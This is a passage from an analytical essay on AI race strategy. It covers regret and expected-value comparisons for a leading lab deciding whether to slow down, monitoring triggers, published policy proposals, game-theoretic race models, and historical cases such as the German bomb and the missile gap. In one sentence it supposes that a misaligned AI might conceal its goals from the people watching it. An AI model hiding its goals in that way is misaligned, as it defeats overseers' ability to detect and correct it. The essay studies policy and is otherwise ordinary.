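The other three states score the same as for ordinary slowing. In state 4 the leader may notice its rival in time, but full speed is fatal, so the score is still 0.

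The plan's largest regret is 70 − 60*m*, which occurs in state 3. This regret can't fall below 10, because the leader still loses 10 points to delay in state 1. A leader that notices half the time (*m* = 0.5) has a largest regret of 40, compared with 70 for ordinary slowing and 90 for racing.

Monitoring also lets the leader tolerate a higher chance of a short lead. At a hazard of 20%, the break-even probability is

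*q*(break-even) = 10 / (66 − 48*m*)

This is 0.15 without monitoring, 0.24 if the leader notices half the time and 0.56 if it always notices. A leader that doesn't monitor gets the same last two figures if it scores a rival's safe win at 60 or 90. An official who dreads a rival's victory and one who doesn't might therefore agree to slow down if the monitoring is good enough. At a hazard of 10% or less, even perfect monitoring doesn't help, because the danger is too small to justify the delay.

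The leader can also race with a trigger, slowing if it notices the danger. If it would notice in time with probability *n*, its regret in state 2 falls from 90 to 90(1 − *n*). Suppose the leader would notice a close rival half the time. Racing with a trigger then has a lower maximum regret than slowing with a trigger only if the leader would notice the danger more than 56% of the time. If it would always notice both in time, racing is better, because the leader loses nothing to delay unless it has to slow.

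The choice between the two flexible plans depends on whether the rival or the danger is easier to detect early. The rival is probably easier to detect, since a misaligned AI might conceal its goals.

Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision makers can "feign adaptivity" to put off hard choices, hoping that the problem will resolve itself or that someone else will have to solve it. A promise to race now and slow down when the danger becomes clear is easy to abuse in this way if nobody has defined "clear".

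### False alarms, hidden rivals and late restarts

A leader that speeds up whenever its rival looks close will sometimes do so when its lead is actually long. If full speed is fatal, such a false alarm turns a safe win into a catastrophe because the leader has relaxed a precaution it needed, as in Safety Valve's worst case.

Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm when the lead is long. The plan then has a regret of 90*f* in state 2. A more sensitive trigger raises both *m* and *f*. The table shows some possible combinations, again with invented numbers.

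| Trigger | Notices a close rival | False alarms | Largest regret | Break-even probability of a short lead (hazard 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70 | 0.15 |
| Cautious | 50% | 10% | 40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 75% | 25% | 25 | 0.22 |
| Jumpy | 90% | 50% | 45 | 0.07 |

The jumpy trigger detects nearly every close rival, but it has a larger maximum regret than the cautious trigger. By expected value, slowing is also harder to justify with the jumpy trigger than with no monitoring.

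False alarms happen. If a leader's trigger for returning to full speed had been a web-design benchmark, Kimi K3 would have set it off in July 2026, even though the model was still far behind at hacking. Companies that want to race also have a motive to exaggerate how close the rival is.

The rival can cause the opposite error by hiding its best models. The leader then can't estimate *m* from its past success at spotting models that the rival chose to release. If the leader has no idea whether it would get a warning, it should list "warned" and "not warned" as separate states, as it should when it doesn't know whether its safety work will succeed. The largest regret is then 70, the same as for ordinary slowing. Monitoring without false alarms can't do worse than ordinary slowing, but the leader shouldn't count on it to do better.

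Even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose the leader needs two months to find out how advanced its rival is and two more to get back to full speed. If it has stopped completely, it loses four months of its lead while it reacts, so the trigger for speeding up again has to be a lead of at least four months. If it starts with a seven-month lead, it reaches that trigger after three months. At half speed, it would lose only two months while reacting, so it could set the trigger at two months and would take ten months to reach it.

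A partial slowdown is much easier to reverse than a complete stop, but it may be less safe because development continues.

### The plans on offer

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. His November 2026 outline for US legislation consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

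Delaying the release of a finished model is unusually easy to reverse, because the company could release it within a day if a rival appeared. A company that had delayed training would have no finished model to release. The drawback of delaying release is that someone could steal the model during the wait.

In planning terms, the embedded evaluators would provide signposts for the hazard. Amodei also wants to change the size of the lead, which Lempert and colleagues would call a shaping action. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, including a Chip Security bill. A robust version of the outline would also need a trigger for shortening the wait, and evidence that the trigger wouldn't go off too easily.

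The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a shorter wait of its own, 14 days, and may increase it over time. The company will also extend its six-week training delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This condition is a signpost for revising the plan, but "satisfied" is too vague to be a precise trigger.

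In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when he should stop the car.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those in the first two rows are for a wait that applies throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development.

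| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay.

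Many estimates put the United States six to nine months ahead of China, and all these delays are shorter than that. By those estimates, the United States could take these measures and keep its lead, but they would add little time for safety work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the safety work takes longer than any lead among the 48 futures, and none of the leader's own plans would work.

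The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is an adaptive plan with failed talks as its trigger. But applying that trigger requires judging China's intentions, and resuming as slowly as possible without losing requires knowing the size of the lead.

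Parrack's proposal tolerates such errors better. He would limit American research computing to perhaps twice what China uses and raise the limit if China's research computing grew, so the plan has a built-in signpost. If American intelligence estimated China's research computing at half its true level, the two sides would have equal amounts, and under the square-root rule the American lead would stay the same. If the true figure were four times the estimate, the United States would work at about 71% of China's speed, and a seven-month lead would still last two years. That should be enough time to discover the mistake, unless China steals the leader's models first.

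RAND's recent work on AI strategy is at an earlier stage. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can realize the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it and competing powers remain stable enough to make that possible. These two conditions could serve as standards for judging plans. The researchers hope to turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies, which would then need testing.

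Nobody seems to have published a full robust analysis of an AI race, which would test competing plans against thousands of possible futures. A few people have proposed building such models. Lifland's model uses probability distributions. Gan comes closer with a regulator that has to keep its promises even if safety research turns out to be weak, but that regulator doesn't face a rival. Lempert and colleagues presented their study as a demonstration of the method and said their model was too simple to guide real policy.

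### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back in

Robust decision-making is meant to help people who can't justify probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether it implicitly uses them. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a similar measure of robustness, the share of acceptable long-run plans that an initial decision leaves open. They acknowledged that using this measure amounts to giving every possibility the same probability, scoring each acceptable result 1 and every other result 0, and maximizing the average score.

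The satisficing counts for the AI leader also amount to equally weighted averages, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. With a minimum score of 25, slowing passes in three of the four states and racing in two, so their averages are 0.75 and 0.5. The counts therefore have the same weakness as equal weights, which is that the result depends on how the leader divides the states. With a minimum of 50, the options tie at two states each. But if the leader splits short leads into those caused by theft and those caused by fast rival progress, racing passes in three of six states and slowing in two.

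The 48 futures have this problem too, because the range of leads chosen determines which plan does best. The three-month and six-month pauses tie when leads run from 1 to 12 months. If the list runs to 24 months, the six-month pause works in 54 of 96 futures and the three-month pause in 42. If it stops at 6 months, the six-month pause never works.

Some versions of the method count probability distributions instead of states, but the result still depends on which distributions are included. One example is the monitored slowdown that detects a close rival half the time, at a hazard of 20%. If the chance of a short lead could be anything from 0 to 50%, slowing has the higher expected value over slightly less than half of that range. If the range is 0 to 30%, slowing has the higher expected value over about four-fifths of it.

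Lempert and colleagues partly answer this by reporting how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice, rather than letting the count decide. They leave the people responsible to judge whether the bad futures are that likely. This makes the main probability explicit. But the ten-to-one figure still assumes that the 51 bad futures are as likely as one another, and that the same is true of the rest, so a different sample of futures could have produced a different figure. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry about hidden probabilities may be answerable, and they defend the idea of "good enough" by comparing it to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. In this analogy the futures are the voters and the plans are the candidates, but the leader would still have to decide which futures to include.

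The flexible pause works in every one of the 48 futures where any other plan does, so it does at least as well as the others no matter how likely each future is. The method is most convincing when it finds such a plan, and least convincing when it ranks plans that fail in different futures. But the flexible pause has this advantage only because the example assumes that the leader always knows when its rival is close and when its safety work is done. If its trigger went off too easily, the plan would do worse than ordinary slowing in futures where the lead was long and full speed was fatal, and the leader would again have to judge how likely those futures were.

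## When the rival is choosing too

A leader that slows, watches its rival and speeds up again is treating the rival's progress as something it can observe but not influence. In the four-state example too, the lead is fixed before the leader chooses, so the choice can't change it. A real rival that sees the leader slow might slow too, because it has less to fear, or speed up, because it now has a chance to win. Game theory studies such choices, where each side's best option depends on what the other does.

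### A rival that reacts

The table of states can include some of this. Whether the rival would match a slowdown is a fact about the rival, just as whether full speed would be fatal is a fact about the technology, so the leader can split each short-lead state in two. If the rival would press on, slowing scores 30 or 0, as before. If it would match the slowdown, the leader keeps its lead and gets time for safety work, so slowing scores 90 whether or not full speed would be fatal.

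This changes the most discouraging result in the original table, which was that a leader convinced its lead is short should race however dangerous full speed is. Let *z* be the chance that the rival would match. With a short lead and a hazard of *h*,

EV(race) = 100(1 − *h*)

EV(slow) = 90*z* + 30(1 − *z*)(1 − *h*)

Slowing is better if the chance that the rival will match it is above 85% at a hazard of 20%, or above 47% at a hazard of 50%. Under minimax regret, this leader switches from racing to slowing as soon as it lists a rival that would match as a possibility, however unlikely, because racing then has a largest regret of 90, compared with 70 for slowing.

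The rival can also react to racing. In the original table, a leader that races is assumed to stay in front, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates, a rival that quadrupled its research compute would double its speed, which would more than cancel the 1.9-to-1 advantage he gives a leading American lab.

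### How two cautious sides end up racing

Suppose two sides are equally advanced and each must choose without seeing the other's choice. If both slow, AI arrives late but safely, and each side has an even chance of winning. If only one slows, the other wins the race, but the full hazard remains. If both race, the hazard is the same and each side has an even chance of winning. The table uses the payoffs from the four-state example and a hazard of 50%.

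| Average payoff to one side | Other side slows | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 60 | 15 |
| It races | 50 | 32.5 |

Each side does best by copying the other. Both slowing and both racing are therefore what game theory calls equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by switching alone. Both sides prefer the one in which they slow, but to reach it each has to trust the other to slow too.

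Caution leads both sides to the worse outcome. Racing guarantees at least 32.5 and slowing only 15, so maximin favors racing. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret is 10 from racing and 17.5 from slowing. A side that maximizes expected value should slow only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to slow. If both race as a precaution, they each get 32.5 instead of the 60 they would get by both slowing, and they create the close race they were afraid of. This can happen even if neither is hostile or mistaken about the technology.

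If the hazard is below 40%, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. As long as the hazard is above about 8%, both would still be better off if both slowed, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They would need an enforceable agreement to slow, because even a side that trusted the other to slow would do better by racing.

Researchers disagree about which of these games the AI race resembles. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear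 once the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, both descriptions can be right, because the game changes as the hazard rises.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Edward Roussel and six colleagues work out where such changes happen in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two countries each choose between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Four other quantities determine what each country should do:

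- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if it makes no difference who wins safely to 1 if the loser gets nothing
- the cost of catastrophe *C*, where 1 means that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable

One of their thresholds is easy to reproduce for two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. With σ at 0.1, a country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 81.8%. It then has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing *C*. The two choices are equally good when

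0.5 = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

which gives a *C* of about 1.59. A country that thinks a catastrophe would be worse than this should pause if its rival does. If σ is 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning only to 67.9%, and the threshold falls to 0.76.

The table lists these thresholds and the higher ones at which a country should pause even if its rival races. Each number in brackets is the same threshold on the scale of the four-state example, where it is the lowest score for a rival's safe win at which the country should pause.

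| Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 (61) | 8.86 (90) |
| 0.2 | 0.76 (43) | 2.16 (68) |

The conversion works because *W* and *C* affect the choice only by changing how a rival's safe win compares with the other two outcomes. A leader that scores a rival's safe win at 30, as in the four-state example, should race in all four cases, while one that scores it at 70 should pause in three of them.

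Roussel and colleagues name four situations that the thresholds create:

- **Preemption:** both countries race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in the example with a 50% hazard.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, and neither would race even if the other did.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

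For equal countries with σ at 0.1, a *C* below 1.59 leads to Preemption, a *C* above 8.86 leads to Safe Harmony, and values in between lead to Trust. Subversion occurs only when one country is ahead, and it most resembles the American worry about China. If a rival's safe win scores 30 and σ is 0.1, the frontrunner should pause against a racing laggard if it would have at least a 93% chance of winning at equal speeds. Pausing cuts a 93% chance to 74%, which improves the laggard's odds enough to make racing worthwhile.

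In this model, both countries eventually pause if the catastrophe is bad enough, but only if pausing can prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is. The example with two equal sides shows how this can happen. If one side is certain to race, disaster is equally likely whether or not the other races, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the other side's choice.

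Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, as UChicago Harris (2026) describes it, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of building advanced AI is negative, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway. But in the model, competitors also slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower. The success of a leader's restraint may therefore depend more on whether rivals believe it will keep to the slower pace than on how much it slows.

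### When the rival matches a slowdown

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the race over time instead of as a single choice. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

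The result depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarizes the danger of racing from the point where AI and safety research are level. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both are possible. Above 1, the firms can sustain restraint, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

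They work through a case at 0.9, where the leader starts slightly ahead. It can slow to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then races on, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival also slows, the leader gets about 0.370 under the same assumptions. The possible gain is almost five times the possible loss, so a leader that maximizes expected value should slow if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to slow too.

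Slowing sets the leader back so little here because a leader that finds itself level with its rival can start racing again. In the four-state example, however, a leader that is overtaken cannot catch up. A leader's willingness to test its rival's intentions should therefore depend heavily on whether it could recover from being wrong.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain. The firms in their model care only about profit, and concern for the rest of the world would make restraint easier still. But restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. In the example above, a firm that races in secret while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research gains half a month of full-speed progress every month. If the rival can see only deployed models and these appear six months late, the racing firm is three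 months ahead when the rival finds out. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would reduce the temptation to race in secret. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline could do this among American companies, but they wouldn't tell the United States what Chinese labs are doing.

A laggard doesn't always take an opportunity to overtake. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model countries that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. According to the paper's public abstract, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard uses it even while behind, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, so letting it catch up can make a disaster less likely. A leader that slows against a moderately hostile rival may face more danger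 once the rival catches up.

### Whether it helps to know how close the rival is

Better information about the lead can make both sides of a race less safe. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal version 2016) gives the best-known version of this argument.

Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A high μ means capability matters more than taking risks.

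Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, where the leader has to cut safety to stop its rival from overtaking. In the first row, the teams are close enough for this 44% of the time. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and takes no risks. The winner cuts safety only if both teams are weak, which happens 25% of the time.

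The second row shows that secrecy isn't always safer than openness. The zeros are also a poor guide for AI leaders, because they require teams not to know their *own* capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work. It is much less true of companies that test their models constantly, so the other two columns are now the relevant comparison.

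Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If *k* is capability minus safety, country 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two equal countries start with full safety and one of them cuts its safety by half. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if *m* is 1, but to 95% if *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners pays better.

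Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the model's main illustration, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they cut safety to win if they learn they are close. Close countries have less reason to cut safety in a less decisive race, so the benefit of openness outweighs the harm.

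A leader that believes a few weeks' lead would decide the contest thus has some reason to worry about publishing precise estimates of the gap. Publishing them is more likely to help if the leader expects a long contest in which luck matters and losers can recover. Anthropic's view that the contest has no finish line supports publishing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with past races. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to hurry a delayed satellite project, whereas South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but each has other possible explanations, and neither shows how much safety anyone gave up.

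They also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, as it would if several companies kept building powerful AI after one had won. Each country then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If both countries' efforts count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, the level of safety they choose falls by 45%, provided it was below the maximum to begin with.

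Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend secrecy, while Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recommends transparency, but the two models concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how *capable* a rival is and then choose once, so they can't reward it for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is *doing* and can respond. A leader could get most of the benefit of transparency with less of the danger by letting inspectors confirm that it has slowed, without publishing a detailed comparison of its AI models with its rival's.

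Even this second kind of transparency can backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium even though both would rather stop together. The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

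In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If a unit of time in the model is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for the other, and both race until disaster. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring could therefore solve the problem, but it could make matters worse if the delay stays above about seven months.

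### What the players are unsure about

These models all contain uncertainty, but only some of it is doubt about the lead.

| Model | What the players don't know | Effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Their rivals' capability, and sometimes their own | Not knowing one's own capability makes the race safer; hiding it from rivals can help or hurt |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, and who will be lucky | Luck usually makes the race safer; secrecy can help or hurt |
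| Roussel and colleagues | Who will win | Pausing becomes rational in more cases |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | What the rival has done recently | Restraint is harder to sustain |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped, or ever would | Usually harder to stop, with the exception above |

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one country always wins, and σ only determines how often the less capable one does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It plays the same role as luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where *m* equals 1/σ. Roussel and colleagues' finding that moderate uncertainty makes pausing more attractive is therefore close to the finding that less decisive races are safer, and doesn't show that a leader unsure of its lead should pause. They leave uncertainty about the size of the gap to future work, though they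 expect it to make a joint pause stable in more cases.

The players in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Roussel, and Fudenberg and Koh also maximize expected payoffs. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know the probability of every level it could have. Knight called this kind of situation risk. An AI leader's problem is harder because the leader doesn't know those probabilities.

Deeper uncertainty could change the choice in the example with a 50% hazard. Suppose each side can say only that the other is between 40% and 90% likely to slow. At the midpoint of 65%, slowing has a slightly higher expected value than racing, 44.3 against 43.9. But an ambiguity-averse side looks at the bottom of the range, where slowing is worth 33 and racing 39.5. Both sides would then race, although each thinks the other will probably slow.

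Doubt about the hazard can instead favor slowing. If both sides act as if the hazard were 60% instead of 50%, each needs to be only 41% confident that the other will slow, down from 64%, to prefer slowing itself. A leader that finds evidence of danger in its own models therefore has a selfish reason to show it to its rival, as long as the evidence doesn't also help the rival catch up. If evidence lowered the rival's estimate of the hazard below 40%, the rival would want to race even if it were sure the leader had slowed.

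## How leaders have acted when they feared a close rival

Models of a race describe what players would do if they pursued their goals consistently, but real leaders may not. Twice in the last century, Americans rushed to build a weapon because they feared a hostile power was close to having it, and both times they overestimated the rival. The essay *Are you really in a race?*, written for people who work on AI, treats the two cases as warnings.

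### The fear of a German bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. He then did more than almost anyone to start the American atomic bomb project, beginning with the letter he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

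Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. According to the essay, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were also scarce. The physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, so fear of an uncontrollable accident may have contributed to the decision.

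The Allies didn't know this. According to Preston (2017), their analysts pieced together fragments of information from many sources and learned there was no German threat only shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* adds that Heisenberg's presence in Germany kept the Allies afraid, and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got.

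The British may have had a useful clue much earlier. According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account in Military History Now, a source at the Vemork plant in Norway told them by summer 1942 that the plant's heavy water (used in some reactors) was going to just two addresses in Germany. At least one was purely academic, which suggested that the work was still experimental. The British didn't pass this on to the Americans. It would have been weak evidence anyway, because Germany might have been pursuing a route to the bomb that needed no heavy water.

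Szilárd's fear was therefore reasonable in 1939, and for the next three years Germany might have started a full program. His reasoning resembles maximin with only the lead treated as uncertain. The worst outcome was Hitler with the only atomic bombs, and only holding back could lead to it. But someone maximizing expected value could have made the same choice. In the four-state example, a leader that scores a rival's win at 0 and puts the hazard at 20% should race if the chance of a short lead is above 11%. Few people in 1939 would have put the chance of a German lead below that.

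The project is harder to justify after the German threat ended. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd. They reiterated that the project's original purpose had been defense against Germany, and asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender and that President Truman make the decision himself. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. By then the bomb had a new purpose, and nobody had agreed in advance to stop the work if the German threat ended. Information about Germany could have changed the decision to race in 1942, but by 1945 it came too late to matter.

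Einstein later called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life. By then he knew that Germany had not been close to building a bomb, which he could not have known in 1939. The essay estimates that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but nobody can check this because it depends on what the United States would have spent on a bomb in peacetime.

### The missile gap

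In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". If the Soviet Union had about a hundred ICBMs, it might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

According to a CIA review (1959), American intelligence expected in August 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs, probably in 1962 and possibly in 1961. One of the CIA histories collected in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* compares the estimate adopted in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

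| Middle of the year | Joint intelligence estimate | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

In a chapter reprinted in the same collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to analysts' earlier prediction of 500 Soviet bombers, roughly the number the Soviet Union would need to attack its presumed targets in the United States. CIA economists cast doubt on this prediction by studying the planes' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten. After the satellite launch, Air Force analysts predicted 500 missiles instead, without changing their assumption about what the Soviet Union wanted.

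Worry about Soviet missiles was reasonable in 1957. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, it was extremely secretive, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept boasting about his missiles. By 1960 the high estimates were much harder to defend. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by mid-1959 and learned of only 25. A CIA analyst calculated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, an effort that should have left many signs. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a declassified estimate from August 1960, reports that analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They still projected 200, 400 or 700 launchers for mid-1963, depending on the agency.

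They had some excuse, because American spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, and the flights stopped after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. But finding nothing is also evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that there is a large program, and thinks each year of searching would have a 50% chance of finding it. After three years without a sighting, the probability should fall to 11%:

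0.5³ / (0.5³ + 1) ≈ 0.11

A leader that maximizes expected value would gradually worry less over the three years of searching, while one using maximin would ignore the search because a large program would still be possible.

In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, and that intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it *could* do. The old approach gave the worst case, which maximin needs, and the new one came closer to the likely case, which matters for expected value. Senators suspected the administration of changing the method to get a better answer. In 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, asked for estimates of both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Ellsberg's compromise between the best estimate and the worst case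 requires both.

The armed services had their own reasons for choosing between the estimates. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower figures. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had "a few" missiles, which was right. The joint estimate was 50 to 100, and the Air Force's was at least 120.

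RAND, which worked for the Air Force, received the Air Force's figures but not the Army's or Navy's. As a precaution, its analysts tested whether their conclusions held if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. This was an early form of testing a plan across many possible futures, but the true number was far below their lowest case. Kaplan notes that some agencies were by then predicting only 50.

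Satellites settled the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), another declassified estimate, records a "sharp downward revision" in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

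Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn experiments, was at RAND during these years and believed he was helping to prevent a nuclear attack. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. In an interview with The Real News Network, he recalled hearing in August 1961 that the head of Strategic Air Command believed there were 1,000 Soviet ICBMs. He then learned there were four. The United States had about 40, by his account, although The American Prospect (1994) gives 185 for that fall.

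Ellsberg concluded that he had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles during the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, but it chose not to. This undermined his belief that it was bent on conquest as Hitler had been.

President Eisenhower had resisted the alarm. When critics began to warn of a missile gap, he had an aide find out what had happened to the earlier bomber gap, and learned how many unsupported assumptions had produced that forecast. The analysts' record gave him a reason to discount their new forecast without relying on secret photographs.

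The correction didn't end the danger, though. The Soviet Union had 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* admits that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. The Soviet Union may have been waiting for a better missile, as the analysts of September 1961 believed. Or the American build-up may have provoked the Soviet one, in which case racing helped create the rival that the United States had wrongly believed it faced.

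### The rival that arrived early

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces an assessment that gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

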